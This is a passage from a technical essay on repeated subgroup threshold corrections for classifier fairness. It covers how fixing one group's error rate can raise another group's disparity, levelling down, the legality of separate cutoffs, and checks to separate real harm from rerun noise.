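The rises on German Credit are harder to interpret. At λ = 10, the first correction covered homeowners with a moderate checking balance and a very long loan for a car or a business. The second scan found women with free housing and a low or moderate checking balance. Nobody belongs to both groups, so the correction cannot have changed any decision in the second group and could only have lowered the expected rates.

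Very low expected rates make the score unstable. At λ = 10, a borrower whose estimated risk is 3 points below average has an expected rate 30 points below the population's FPR, and the scan sets any negative expected rate to zero. Flagged borrowers with expected rates near zero then dominate the score. Three of them with an expected rate of 1% would together score 13.8. In a separate experiment, scores sometimes rose with λ, which Menghani and colleagues attributed to similarly low expected rates. The TPR score from the first scan on German Credit also rose, from 37.9 at λ = 0 to 44.0 at λ = 3, although a higher λ should account for more of the gap.

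Another problem with the group of women with free housing is that the dataset does not reliably record sex. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) found that many studies of group fairness still extracted sex from the faulty variable years after the corrected documentation came out. The rise on COMPAS is therefore the best evidence of the four that a correction can make another group's disparity worse.

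#### The termination proof

Menghani and colleagues do prove that a loop ends, but it is a loop inside a single scan. If the top subgroup has a lower average risk than its complement, the algorithm raises its members' estimated risks until the averages match, and searches again. It makes a similar adjustment if limiting the expected rates to between 0 and 1 has made them too low on average. Both adjustments can only raise the expected rates, which cannot exceed 1, and the authors conclude that the process must terminate. (Strictly, this shows that the rates converge, which is slightly weaker than stopping after a finite number of steps.)

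The proof does not cover the outer loop of corrections. Overwriting can replace a high threshold with a lower one, so thresholds can go down as well as up, and the proof does not rule out the loop returning to thresholds it has already used.

The adjustments inside a scan can also make it miss a subgroup. Raising some people's estimated risks lowers the score of every other subgroup that contains them, so one scan could miss a subgroup with a real disparity and the next could detect it.

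#### Replication

No independent replication of the repeated corrections seems to have appeared, and the paper is still a preprint. The Machine Learning for Good Laboratory, Neill's group at New York University, has announced other papers and awards up to 2025 but no published version of this one. Replication would not be difficult, because the code and both datasets are public. The authors fixed the random seed at 100 for each experiment, so running the loop with other seeds would be an easy way to check whether the same subgroups and rises appear again.

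### Randomized thresholds

Menghani and colleagues also consider a remedy that needs no scan. It draws a separate threshold for each person, uniformly from the range θ − Δ to θ + Δ, where θ is the usual threshold. The chance of a positive decision then increases gradually with the score instead of jumping from 0% to 100%. If everyone in group A has risk p(A), everyone in group B has a lower risk p(B), and the scores equal the risks, then

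FPR(A) − FPR(B) ≤ [p(A) − p(B)] / 2Δ

The gap therefore meets the fairness criterion if λ is at least 1/(2Δ). For the groups with risks of 51% and 49%, drawing the threshold from between 0.4 and 0.6 gives FPRs of 55% and 45%. This reduces the gap from 100 points to 10, which meets the criterion if λ is 5.

The proof assumes that all members of a group have the same risk, and the guarantee can fail without that assumption. Suppose half of the true negatives in one group score 0.6 and half score 0.2, while everyone in another group scores 0.4, so the average is 0.4 in both. With thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, the first group's FPR is 50% and the second's is 0%, although under the guarantee there should be no gap for any value of λ when the average risks are equal.

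Drawing thresholds from the whole range between 0 and 1 avoids this, because each person's chance of a positive decision then equals their score. But it makes the classifier much less useful. In the earlier example of two groups with scores of 0.6 and 0.2, fully random thresholds would leave the first group's FPR at 33% and raise the second's from 11% to 24%. The gap would narrow only because the classifier would wrongly flag more people in the second group. It would also miss more reoffenders in both groups, with the TPR falling from 75% to 50% in the first and from 43% to 37% in the second.

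A smaller amount of randomness can help with the quantile rule when many people share the score at the boundary. A program can flag a random fraction of them to reach the target exactly. Hardt and colleagues' random choice between two thresholds is similar. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) extends the idea to intersections of several attributes. One version chooses the thresholds first and then the probabilities, and another optimises them together. In this setting, randomisation can improve fairness between intersections even when it makes the predictions worse.

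The objection to all these methods is that they make individual decisions arbitrary. Whether randomization satisfies *individual fairness*, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment, depends on whether one looks at the probabilities or the decisions. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that for some problems no fixed threshold can give similar people similar outcomes. A random threshold can do so on average if no single value has a positive probability, as is the case with a uniform draw.

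Hardt and colleagues' method can still treat people with nearly equal scores differently, because the chance of a positive decision jumps at each of the two thresholds. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) points out that these jumps violate individual fairness even if the underlying scores respect it. The probabilities can also differ between groups, so members of one group may have no access to the odds that members of another get.

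Menghani and colleagues accept that the extra variation makes randomization undesirable. They add that the courts already involve some randomness, since defendants may by chance come before a harsher or more lenient judge. This is accurate, but it is a weak reason to add more randomness.

### Whether the law permits different cutoffs

A correction that works statistically may still be illegal. In the United States, 42 U.S.C. § 2000e–2(l), which Congress added in 1991, forbids employers to "use different cutoff scores for" employment-related tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It also forbids adjusting the scores or otherwise altering the results on those grounds, so an employer cannot keep the same cutoff and add points for one group instead.

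If COMPAS were a hiring test, this provision would rule out the single correction by race and all nine FPR corrections in the table, because every subgroup is defined partly by race. The provision does not list age or criminal record as grounds, so it would not itself prevent a different cutoff for people with more than five prior offences. An employer could limit the scan to such attributes, but then the loop could reduce a racial disparity only indirectly.

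The same section of the statute also makes employers liable for some disparities that a scan might find. An employment practice with a disparate impact on a protected group is unlawful unless the employer shows that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer with a biased test therefore has to change the test or move the cutoff for everyone, and cannot set a separate cutoff for the group that fares worse. Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that disparate impact is easier to prove against an algorithm than against a human manager, because anyone with access can rerun the algorithm under controlled conditions. If so, the law is better suited to scanning for disparities than to correcting them one subgroup at a time.

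The statute covers only employment, and bail and lending come under other rules. A court or public agency that set thresholds by race would have to dewith the Equal Protection Clause of the Constitution. The Supreme Court relied on that clause in 2023 to reject race-conscious university admissions, even those meant to remedy social discrimination, and Kim and Eisler treat the decision as a sign that disparate-impact law itself is now in difficulty. They also report that in June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion indicating that the Trump administration would no longer pursue disparate-impact claims. A later administration could reverse that policy, but the ban on separate cutoffs in employment tests would stay in force because it is an act of Congress.

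## Why correcting one group raises disparity for another

A subgroup's disparity is its own false positive rate minus everyone else's, so it rises if the group's rate rises or everyone else's falls. Removing false positives from one group lowers the comparison rate for every group outside it. Menghani and colleagues attribute the increases in top scores between scans on COMPAS and German Credit to this effect. Corrections can also change how people are treated, because groups share members and a higher threshold misses more true positives.

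### A formula for the change

Suppose a group T has n true negatives and there are m true negatives outside it. A correction somewhere in the population removes k_in false positives inside T and k_out outside it. T's FPR falls by k_in/n and its complement's falls by k_out/m, so

change in T's disparity = k_out/m − k_in/n

T's disparity rises when the correction spares a larger share of the true negatives outside T than of those inside. If T has a quarter of all the true negatives, for example, it must also have at least a quarter of those spared to avoid a rise.

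If T has no members in the corrected group, k_in is zero and T's disparity always rises. If T contains the whole corrected group, k_out is zero and T's disparity always falls. With partial overlap, T's disparity can rise or fall. Using λ to allow for differences in risk does not affect the change, because the allowed gap depends on estimated risks, which a new threshold does not change.

A rise in a group's disparity isn't necessarily a problem. In ProPublica's data, police did not rearrest 1,488 of the white defendants, 349 of whom had a medium or high rating. Their FPR is 23.5%, against 37.7% for everyone else, so their disparity is −14.2 points. Raising the threshold for Black defendants to 0.5 removes about 189 false positives among the 2,475 defendants who are not white and were not rearrested. This lowers the comparison group's FPR by 7.6 points, which raises the disparity for white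 defendants to −6.6 points. White defendants still have the lower rate, so a scan for high FPRs would ignore them. But if a group's disparity starts near zero, a similar rise can leave it with a higher FPR than everyone else.

### Three separate groups

In a hypothetical example, three districts, North, Central and South, have 100 true negatives each and FPRs of 50%, 30% and 10%. The FPR outside North is 20%, so North's disparity is 30 points. The FPR outside Central is 30%, the average of 50% and 10%, so Central's disparity is zero.

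The loop corrects North first and lowers its FPR to 20%, which removes 30 false positives. For Central, k_in is 0, k_out is 30 and m is 200, so its disparity rises from 0 to 15 points even though none of its decisions changed. The next correction lowers Central's FPR to 15%, which leaves North 7.5 points above its complement, and so on.

To track the effect on true positives as well, suppose each district also has 100 actual positives and the same ROC curve, on which the TPR is the square root of the FPR. For example, an FPR of 25% gives a TPR of 50%.

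| Corrections so far | FPR, North | FPR, Central | FPR, South | Largest disparity (points) | False positives | Missed true positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 30 (North) | 90 | 143 |
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 10% | 15 (Central) | 60 | 169 |
| 2 | 20% | 15% | 10% | 7.5 (North) | 45 | 185 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 15% | 10% | 3.75 (Central) | 37.5 | 194 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 11.25% | 10% | 1.9 (North) | 33.75 | 199 |
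| 5 | 10.6% | 11.25% | 10% | 0.9 (Central) | 31.9 | 202 |
| Limit | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 | 30 | 205 |

The largest disparity halves with each correction. With so few people, a significance test would probably stop the loop after two corrections, when the top log-likelihood score is only 0.9. With larger districts, the loop would continue further down the table.

Central's sudden disparity depends on the choice of comparison. *Towards Standardizing AI Bias Exploration* (2024) lists several possibilities, including comparing a group with its complement, with the whole population, or with each other group in turn. Measured against the whole population, Central's disparity rises from 0 to 10 points instead of 15. (The gap from the complement is always the gap from the population multiplied by all true negatives and divided by those outside the group. An appendix by Menghani and colleagues divides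 by those inside the group, but the slip cancels out of their criterion.)

*Aequitas* (2018), an audit toolkit, compares every group with a fixed reference group, such as the largest, the one with the lowest rate or a historically favoured one. With South as the reference, Central's disparity is 20 points both before and after North's correction. The rise in Central's disparity against everyone else is therefore partly an artefact, but Central's FPR was also three times South's from the start. This didn't show in the comparison with everyone else because North was as far above Central as South was below it.

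### Levelling down

All three rates approach 10% because each correction lowers one district's rate to an average that includes South's, and nothing ever raises South's. The lowest starting rate determines the common level in this loop, even though nobody chose 10% as the right rate. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) point out in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that most group fairness criteria don't specify the level at which groups should be equal. A classifier can meet them by giving everyone a positive decision or by giving nobody one.

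By the end, the loop has removed 60 false positives and added 62 missed true positives. The trade-off gets worse with repeated corrections, from about 0.9 missed true positives added per false positive removed in the first correction to about 1.5 in the fifth. If both errors count equally, the total rises from 233 to 235. Setting all three FPRs at 25% would have made them just as equal with 225 errors.

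The errors may not be equally bad. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates that a false negative is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false positive in settings relevant to risk assessment. Even at a ratio of 2.6, the combined harm in the example rises by 22%. Someone who gives more weight to needless detention would use a lower ratio and might welcome the result.

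The loop is an improvement for people wrongly rated as future offenders, since North and Central end up with South's low rate of such errors. When a positive decision helps the person who receives it, the loop becomes levelling down, which means reaching equality by making better-off groups worse off without helping the others.

Suppose a cancer screening program finds 90% of cases in North, 70% in Central and 50% in South, with 100 cases in each. A loop that searches for high TPRs and lowers them goes through the same sequence of gaps, and every rate approaches 50%. The program then misses 150 cases instead of 90, and patients in South gain nothing. If the loop instead searches for low TPRs and lowers the threshold for those groups, every rate approaches 90%, but there are more false alarms.

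Mittelstadt and colleagues use a similar case, in which a system misses more future lung cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Its designers can flag more of the Black patients about whom the system is least certain, until the loss of accuracy becomes unacceptable. If a gap remains, they can close it only by flagging fewer white patients. This is levelling down, because it leaves more white patients undiagnosed and does nothing for Black patients. Changing uncertain cases in both groups loses the least accuracy, so a program required to produce equality while preserving as much accuracy as possible will tend to flag fewer white patients anyway.

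It is less clear how often levelling down happens. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits and found that each raised the disadvantaged group's rate and lowered the advantaged group's. These results alone don't prove levelling down, because one group's loss might have been necessary for the other's gain. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that such losses are avoidable, because setting a minimum rate for each group can improve results for disadvantaged groups without making others worse off. They also cite work on computer vision in which most fairness methods reduced the average true positive rate of every group.

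In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern on tabular data like that in COMPAS and German Credit. They tested eight methods on 32 prediction tasks with one protected attribute each, for 256 combinations. The TPR of the less privileged group rose significantly in 142 of these, and that of the privileged group fell in 130. They call the pattern zero-sum because one group's gain accompanies another's loss. That is at least better than a loss with no gain, but it offers little reassurance about a loop that only raises thresholds. Most of the tested methods can move both groups towards each other, whereas such a loop cannot increase any group's TPR.

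Chen and colleagues also tried applying the best of the eight methods to the less privileged group alone. Compared with applying it to everyone, this gave the privileged group significantly more favourable decisions in 19 of the 32 tasks, while the less privileged group did about as well. But the gap in favourable decisions was significantly larger in 16 tasks. An auditor who saw only the gap would have preferred applying the method to everyone, which left the privileged group worse off without helping the less privileged group.

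A binding minimum rate for each group can prevent a system from improving its equality score by pushing the better-off group down. For this reason, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a baseline for each group. Equalising the share of each group that reaches some minimum is a weaker safeguard. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns that a system can meet that requirement by lowering the share in every group.

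### Groups that share members

The districts have no residents in common, but most subgroups in a scan overlap. Changing one group's threshold also changes the FPR of every group that shares affected members with it.

Suppose a population has 400 true negatives, 200 women and 200 men. The scan picks out people under 25, who include 20 of these women and 80 of these men. Raising the threshold for under-25s removes 5 false positives among the women and 25 among the men. Women make up half of the true negatives but get only a sixth of this reduction, so their FPR falls by 2.5 points while men's falls by 12.5. Women's disparity relative to men therefore rises by 10 points, even though the correction helped some women and harmed none.

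The outcome is worse if an earlier correction gave women a higher threshold than the new one. Overwriting it then lowers the threshold for the 20 young women. If 8 of them score between the two thresholds, the classifier flags them again, and k_in is −8. If the correction also spares 30 young men, women's disparity rises by 30/200 + 8/200, or 19 points, of which 15 come from sparing the young men and 4 come from new false positives among women.

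Real attributes are often correlated, which makes uneven effects like these more likely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) cites one study that found correlations between attributes influenced such side effects most, and another in which fixing one attribute made others less fair in 57.5% of scenarios on average. But in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025), several methods kept the side effect on the other attribute to 5% or less.

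Adjusting scores instead of thresholds can cause the same problem. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that Meta uses to make scores match outcome frequencies in many overlapping groups. The paper notes that adjusting the scores in one region of the data can harm predictions in others. The program therefore works in several rounds, each starting from the scores the previous round produced.

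### The other error

Raising a threshold lowers both the FPR and the TPR, so closing a gap in one can open a gap in the other. Suppose a subgroup has an FPR of 40% and a TPR of 70%, while everyone else has an FPR of 20% and the same TPR. The quantile rule raises the subgroup's threshold until its FPR is 20%, which might lower its TPR to 50%. The FPR gap is gone, but the classifier now misses half of the subgroup's actual positives and 30% of everyone else's. Raising the threshold for everyone else would close the TPR gap but reopen the FPR gap, because their FPR would fall below 20%.

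This is most likely when the scores are less accurate for the subgroup, as in this example. When both rates are high because the group's scores are high overall, a single correction can narrow both gaps, as raising the threshold for Black defendants did on COMPAS.

Even if a designer manages to equalise both error rates, a third quantity will differ whenever base rates do. Chouldechova shows this with an equation that holds for any group:

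FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Here p is the group's base rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of people with positive decisions who belong to the positive class. For Black defendants in ProPublica's table, p is 51.4%, the PPV is 63.0% and the TPR is 72.0%, which gives the observed FPR of 44.8%.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, their FPRs must be in the same ratio as their values of p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate. In Chouldechova's version of the COMPAS data, the base rates are 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. These give values of 1.04 and 0.64, so the FPR would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. All three measures can be equal across the two groups only if the classifier makes no false positives or finds no true positives. This is why separate thresholds on COMPAS brought the error rates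 together but widened the gap in predictive value. No sequence of threshold corrections can avoid this conflict, so someone has to decide which inequality to accept.

### Which of these changes are harms

Central's disparity rises from 0 to 15 points even though every Central resident receives the same decision as before. In Chouldechova's simple model of sentencing, defendants with a high rating receive the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum, so the average extra penalty for people who would not have reoffended is their FPR multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If that difference is ten months, these defendants serve an extra three months on average in Central, both before and after North's correction. Central's disparity grows only because shorter sentences in North reduce the average elsewhere from three months to one and a half.

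By contrast, decisions did get worse for the eight young women whom the classifier flags again, and for a patient whose cancer goes undetected because of a higher threshold. A disparity figure alone does not distinguish these cases from Central's, so an audit should also report each group's FPR and TPR before and after every correction. *M²FGB* (2025) judges a classifier by its result for the worst-off group instead of by the gap between groups. By that standard, the first correction in the example is a clear success because it lowers the highest FPR from 50% to 30%.

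Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, goes further and argues that unequal FPRs are not unfair in themselves. Long imagines a teacher who grades two sections of a course by the same standard, and whose B grades are correct 80% of the time in both. The first section has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and the second has the reverse. The teacher wrongly gives a B to 2 of the 20 A papers in the first section and to 4 of the 10 in the second, so the FPRs are 10% and 40%. A student in the second section whose A paper received a B can complain about the mistake, but has no reason to wish to be in the first section, because the teacher would have graded the same paper the same way there.

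The argument is persuasive when one threshold applies to everyone and the scores are equally reliable for each group. In the loop, however, it counts against the correction. Before North's correction, nobody in Central had a reason to prefer North's threshold. Afterwards, a Central resident who scores between the old threshold and North's new one gets a high rating, while a North resident with the same score does not. Central's residents have a fair complaint unless the scores overstated risk in North, in which case the new threshold only makes up for that. But their complaint is about the unequal thresholds, and it would be just as strong if the disparity had stayed at zero.

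The case for also considering relative position is strongest when people compete for something scarce. Suppose landlords with 100 flats reject anyone with a high rating and choose tenants at random from the rest. In the example, Central has about 115 residents with low ratings. North's correction raises the total across the three districts from 353 to 409, so Central's expected share falls from 33 flats to 28, even though its residents' ratings haven't changed. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that reducing one group's advantage can be justified in such cases, as with funding for men's and women's college sports. They reject it for goods such as accurate cancer screening, where a better result for one patient takes nothing from another.

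A group's FPR relative to other groups can also affect how people see that group. Long accepts that a high FPR can entrench discrimination if people draw harmful conclusions from it, and Central might attract more suspicion once it has the highest rate of the three. That would harm Central, but whether it happens depends on who sees the figures and how they react.

Equal rates also do not guarantee equal standing. Mittelstadt and colleagues recall that Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools instead of integrating them, and that the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Black and white residents then had equal access because neither group had any public pools, but Black residents had gained no place to swim and the city had openly shown its contempt for them.

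## Checking the other groups after a correction

A correction is designed to narrow the gap it targets and almost always does, so a smaller gap afterwards is weak evidence that the correction was worthwhile. An auditor also needs to know whether other groups' error rates rose, and whether any increase is larger than chance would produce.

### What to record

After each correction, an auditor should record the FPR and TPR of every group, and of every intersection large enough to measure, next to the previous values. Gaps between groups can, on their own, hide serious harm. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) give an example from a public college in Ontario, using student records and a model they built to stand in for the college's commercial early-warning system. It predicts at enrolment which students will complete their programmes, so that advisers can contact the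 others. A positive decision means "predicted to succeed", and a false positive is a struggling student whom no adviser contacts.

McConvey and colleagues tested six methods that adjust a finished model's outputs for one attribute at a time. One of them flipped predictions to equalise TPRs by gender. The TPR gap between women and men shrank from 3.5 points to 0.3, and the FPR gap shrank from 15.5 points to 10.3. But the FPR itself rose from 56.1% to 83.7% for women and from 40.6% to 73.4% for men. At these rates, advisers would miss about 3,400 more struggling students among the 42,138 in the test data. Overall accuracy also fell, from about 84% to 79%, so the record should include accuracy too.

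Counting the changed decisions in each group also helps. Another method changed 706 predictions to correct a disparity between domestic and international students, and all 706 were for international students. The model already predicted success for 91.6% of international students, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. McConvey and colleagues' implementation treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one, so it raised the international students' FPR from 56.3% to 77.3% and widened the disparity.

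Finally, the record should name the worst-off group. A different group can become the worst off while the lowest accuracy stays the same, and a table of minimum values would not show this.

Some groups are too small for any of these figures to be reliable. The college's test data included 42 students whose gender was unknown, of whom 18 succeeded and 24 did not. One method raised their FPR from 29.2% to 41.7%, a difference of three students. Before the change, the 95% confidence interval for that FPR was already 12% to 48%.

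### Measuring rerun noise

*On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reviews several studies in which changing the random seed alone considerably altered fairness measures. In one, researchers trained 25 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their seeds. The results varied so much that the researchers questioned the value of some bias corrections.

Rerunning a method with different seeds measures only the variation that the seeds cause. McConvey and colleagues ran one method with 20 seeds, and the FPR for the 42 students of unknown gender was 29.2% every time. The seed affected only a small auxiliary model, so the reruns could not show how much the rate would vary with different students. The confidence interval estimates that variation because McConvey and colleagues calculated it by resampling the students.

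The correction loop does not retrain the underlying model, so a useful rerun would draw a new sample of people and repeat the whole scan with new random starts. Menghani and colleagues did not report such reruns as a baseline for the rises they found on COMPAS and German Credit.

#### A benchmark on census data

The most detailed comparison with rerun noise comes from a benchmark that uses the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. The benchmark tests logistic regressions that predict employment, income, moving house and public health coverage. Each test uses data from either a later period or a state left out of the training data. The four tasks, these splits and five seeds combine to make 560 clusters. Each cluster has eleven scenarios, ten of which hide some or all of the race and sex labels to imitate incomplete records.

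Every scenario had five candidates, including the uncorrected model. Reweighing gave training records different weights according to group and outcome. Feature mixing and protected-group mixing added synthetic records made by blending real ones. Threshold optimization gave each group its own threshold to satisfy equalized odds, so it is the closest to the corrections in the loop. However, it corrected by race or sex, and the benchmark did not scan for the worst subgroup or repeat any correction.

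The analysis covers cases in which a correction reduced a race or sex gap by at least 1 percentage point. It tests whether the gap between intersections of race and sex widened, or whether accuracy fell for the worst-off intersection. It excludes intersections with fewer than 25 people in the test data, which leaves about 12 of the 18 on average.

| Method | Cases with a smaller race or sex gap | Either intersectional measure worse | Gap between intersections wider | Worst-off intersection less accurate |
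|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | 4,346 | 29.6% | 4.3% | 26.7% |
| Feature mixing | 4,829 | 36.2% | 15.7% | 25.5% |
| Protected-group mixing | 6,832 | 65.4% | 19.1% | 57.9% |
| Equalized-odds thresholds | 15,147 | 94.2% | 13.4% | 93.0% |
| All four methods | 31,154 | 69.9% | 13.7% | 65.6% |
| Reruns with no correction | 2,714 | 55.0% | 26.8% | 41.7% |

The last row, the baseline, compares pairs of uncorrected models that have the same task and split but different seeds, and treats one as if it were a correction of the other. In 2,714 comparisons, a race or sex gap happened to shrink by at least a point, and an intersectional measure got worse in 55.0% of these. This baseline makes the overall figure of 69.9% much less alarming.

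Reweighing and feature mixing are below the baseline, but this does not prove they are harmless. The benchmark compared each corrected model with an uncorrected model that had the same seed, and therefore the same sample of people. The reruns drew different samples, so their results include noise that is absent from the comparisons with corrected models. The baseline also had complete race and sex labels, unlike most of the corrected cases.

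Rerunning with a different seed also affected which correction an auditor would choose. With complete labels, the best-scoring candidate changed in 53.8% of comparisons, and in 66.1% when candidates were scored by the accuracy of the worst-off group.

### What the equalized-odds thresholds did

Nearly all of the 94.2% for equalized-odds thresholds, which is far above the baseline, comes from lower accuracy in the worst-off intersection. Where that accuracy fell, the median drop was 12.3 points. The thresholds widened the gaps between intersections in only 13.4% of cases, half as often as the reruns, and on average they narrowed the equalized-odds gap between intersections by 8.7 points.

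Part of the drop occurs because the optimizer maximised balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of actual negatives correctly classified, while the other candidates were optimised for plain accuracy. The two measures can move in opposite directions when one class is rare. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are actual positives. A threshold that finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 40 others has an accuracy of 84% and a balanced accuracy of 67.5%. A lower threshold that finds 150 and wrongly flags 200 reduces accuracy to 75% but raises balanced accuracy to 75%.

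Using balanced accuracy for the worst-off intersection reduces the result from 94.2% to 74.6% and the rerun baseline from 55.0% to 50.2%. The excess over the baseline falls from 39.2 to 24.4 percentage points, which is still large. Replacing logistic regression with a random forest changes the original result only slightly, from 94.2% to 93.5%.

#### From 94.2% to 61.7%

The thresholds reduced overall accuracy by an average of 13.3 points, and by almost 23 points in the task about moving house. Few auditors would accept such a correction. Among configurations that kept accuracy within the allowed margin, 61.7% had a worse intersectional measure (95% confidence interval 53.5% to 70.1%). The interval includes the baseline of 55.0%, so the result is not distinguishable from rerun noise.

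This is only partly reassuring. The 61.7% is based on just 256 of the 15,147 cases, less than 2%, and its interval includes an excess of 15 points. The accuracy filter also removes many of the cases in which an intersection lost a lot, because overall accuracy is an average across the groups. The 61.7% figure is relevant to an auditor who rejects inaccurate corrections, while 94.2% and 74.6% are more relevant to someone who installs the optimizer without checking accuracy.

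#### Who bore the loss

The worst-off intersection lost 13.3 points of accuracy on average, the same as the whole population, so there is little sign that the correction singled it out. Levelling down is the better explanation, since the gaps narrowed while accuracy fell for both.

The two averages could hide a larger loss in another intersection. The largest loss in a single intersection exceeded the population's loss by 7.6 points, but this excess was also 5.6 points in the reruns. With balanced accuracy, the excess was lower after correction than in the baseline. Where the worst-off intersection's accuracy fell, its balanced accuracy typically fell by 3.6 points less than the population's.

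The case for levelling down is strongest for accuracy, because a lower threshold can make a classifier less accurate while finding more true positives, who may benefit from a positive decision. The average accuracy figures cannot show whether this happened, which is another reason to record the FPR and TPR separately.

One effect was distinguishable from noise. When the worst-off intersection became less accurate, the thresholds changed which intersection was worst off 73.4% of the time (confidence interval 71.2% to 75.7%), compared with 58.4% in the reruns (52.8% to 63.8%). Levelling down alone cannot explain the difference, because an equal loss for every intersection would leave their order unchanged.

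The high baseline is unsurprising because the worst-off intersection after threshold optimization had a median of 134 people in the test data. At that size, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so intersections with similar accuracy can easily switch ranks by chance. If the next scan in a correction loop shows a different worst subgroup, that is therefore weak evidence that the last correction caused harm.

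The 15-point excess is probably real, but the comparison is not perfectly matched. The 73.4% covers only cases in which the worst-off intersection lost accuracy, while the 58.4% appears to cover every pair of reruns. The ranking also uses plain accuracy, and intersections with different base rates lose different amounts of accuracy when the threshold moves. The optimizer's objective may therefore explain some of the changes in rank.

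### Harm to attributes left out of the correction

In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) studied how correcting for one protected attribute affects fairness for another. They tested eleven methods with four types of model on five datasets, including COMPAS. Each dataset had two protected attributes, such as race and sex. They corrected for one, measured three kinds of fairness gap for the other, and repeated every experiment 20 times with new random splits of the data.

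The left-out attribute's gap widened in 57.5% of scenarios on average, but a method with no effect would make the average slightly worse about half the time. A more informative figure is the share of scenarios in which the gap widened by a statistically significant and large amount, which was 29.1% overall and ranged from 1.7% to 69.2% across methods.

Reject-option classification changes decisions near the threshold to favour the disadvantaged group. It produced one of the worst results in the study by Chen and colleagues, widening the gap for the attribute left out of the correction in 85.0% of scenarios. They explain that non-white men and white women often have scores near the threshold because each group has one privileged attribute and one unprivileged one. Correcting for sex therefore gives white women more favourable decisions and non-white men fewer, which narrows the gap by sex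 but widens the gap by race.

They also found less harm where the two privileged groups overlapped more, with a correlation of −0.64 across ten tasks. The evidence is thin because the tasks come from only five datasets. Two of those datasets are different years of the same medical survey, with almost identical overlap between race and sex, yet the gap left out of the correction widened in 64% to 74% of scenarios in one and 49% to 52% in the other.

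Equalized-odds post-processing did best of the eleven methods, widening the left-out gap in 22.5% of scenarios and by a large amount in only 3.3%. This agrees with the census benchmark, where equalized-odds thresholds seldom widened the gap between intersections. Accuracy fell by about 1.3 points in Chen and colleagues' experiments but by 13.3 in the census benchmark. The balanced-accuracy objective probably explains much of this difference.

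The effect of a correction is harder to predict for some groups than for others. In later experiments on 12 tasks with several protected attributes, Chen and colleagues found that corrections tended to lower the rates of the most privileged intersection and raise those of the two least privileged. Rates for the second most privileged intersection rose about as often as they fell. An auditor who checked only the top and bottom groups would miss these changes.

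Averages can hide harm in language models too. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* found that training to reduce gender bias improved overall results but increased bias about physical appearance in ambiguous contexts.

### Corrections on clinical data

Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026, *FairSelect*) tested twelve fairness techniques with seven types of model, separately and in combination. They first created synthetic datasets, each with a bias that one of the techniques was meant to correct. Single techniques reduced the equalized-odds gap by an average of 0.018, and combinations by 0.033.

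The results were much worse on real data. Souligne and colleagues trained models to predict strokes in patients with atrial fibrillation and tested them on 2,383 patients from other states. Only 22.3% of techniques used alone narrowed the equalized-odds gap across race and gender, and the average gap grew by 0.072. Among combinations of techniques, 26.2% narrowed the gap, and the average gap grew by 0.163.

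These averages look bad, but Souligne and colleagues did not report confidence intervals or a rerun baseline. About 353 test patients had a stroke. If strokes were equally common in every group, there would be about 50 among Black women and 50 among Black men, so one patient would change either group's TPR by 2 percentage points. Some of the techniques may therefore have been correcting differences that were due to chance.

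However, random changes should narrow the gap about as often as they widen it, and the 22.3% success rate is far below half. Some of the harm is therefore probably real, although techniques that changed nothing also count as failures and every result depends on the same test patients. At least one reported success looks wrong. Souligne and colleagues report that a combination reduced a support vector machine's gap by 0.362, to 0.138, but they list that model's original gap as only 0.174.

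The Ontario study's results on levelling down are similar to the census benchmark's. One of its methods set separate thresholds so that about half of each group would receive a positive decision. Positive rates were between 44% and 50% in every large group, but the TPR fell from 96.6% to 59.3% for women and from 98.1% to 50.0% for international students. The college would have to contact about half of its new students, far more than its advisers could handle.

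These studies give good reason to check other groups after every correction. In all of them, the harm depends heavily on the method, so a high average across many methods poorly predicts the harm from any one of them. None of the studies tested the repeated loop, and the Ontario study did not test intersections.

### A checklist for new disparities

When a group's disparity rises after a correction, the following checks help to separate harm from noise:

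1. **Check the group's own decisions.** If none of them changed, the rise comes entirely from lower error rates elsewhere.
2. **Compare both error rates with their earlier values.** A gap can narrow while the FPR or TPR gets worse for everyone.
3. **Convert the change into a number of people.** If it comes down to two or three, collect more data before making another correction.
4. **Repeat the audit without the correction.** Use new samples as well as new seeds, and see how often an equally large disparity appears.
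5. **Apply the same rules to the baseline.** The reruns need the same minimum group size, accuracy limit and definition of harm as the corrected results.
6. **See whether the same group stands out each time.** If the worst-off group keeps changing between reruns, its identity after one correction means little.
7. **Confirm the disparity on a holdout set.** The people in it should have played no part in choosing the subgroup or its threshold.

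## When the loop settles and when it cycles

The loop settled in the three-district example because each person lived in only one district. When groups share members, correcting one group's threshold can undo the correction for another, and the loop may never end.

### A cycle between two groups

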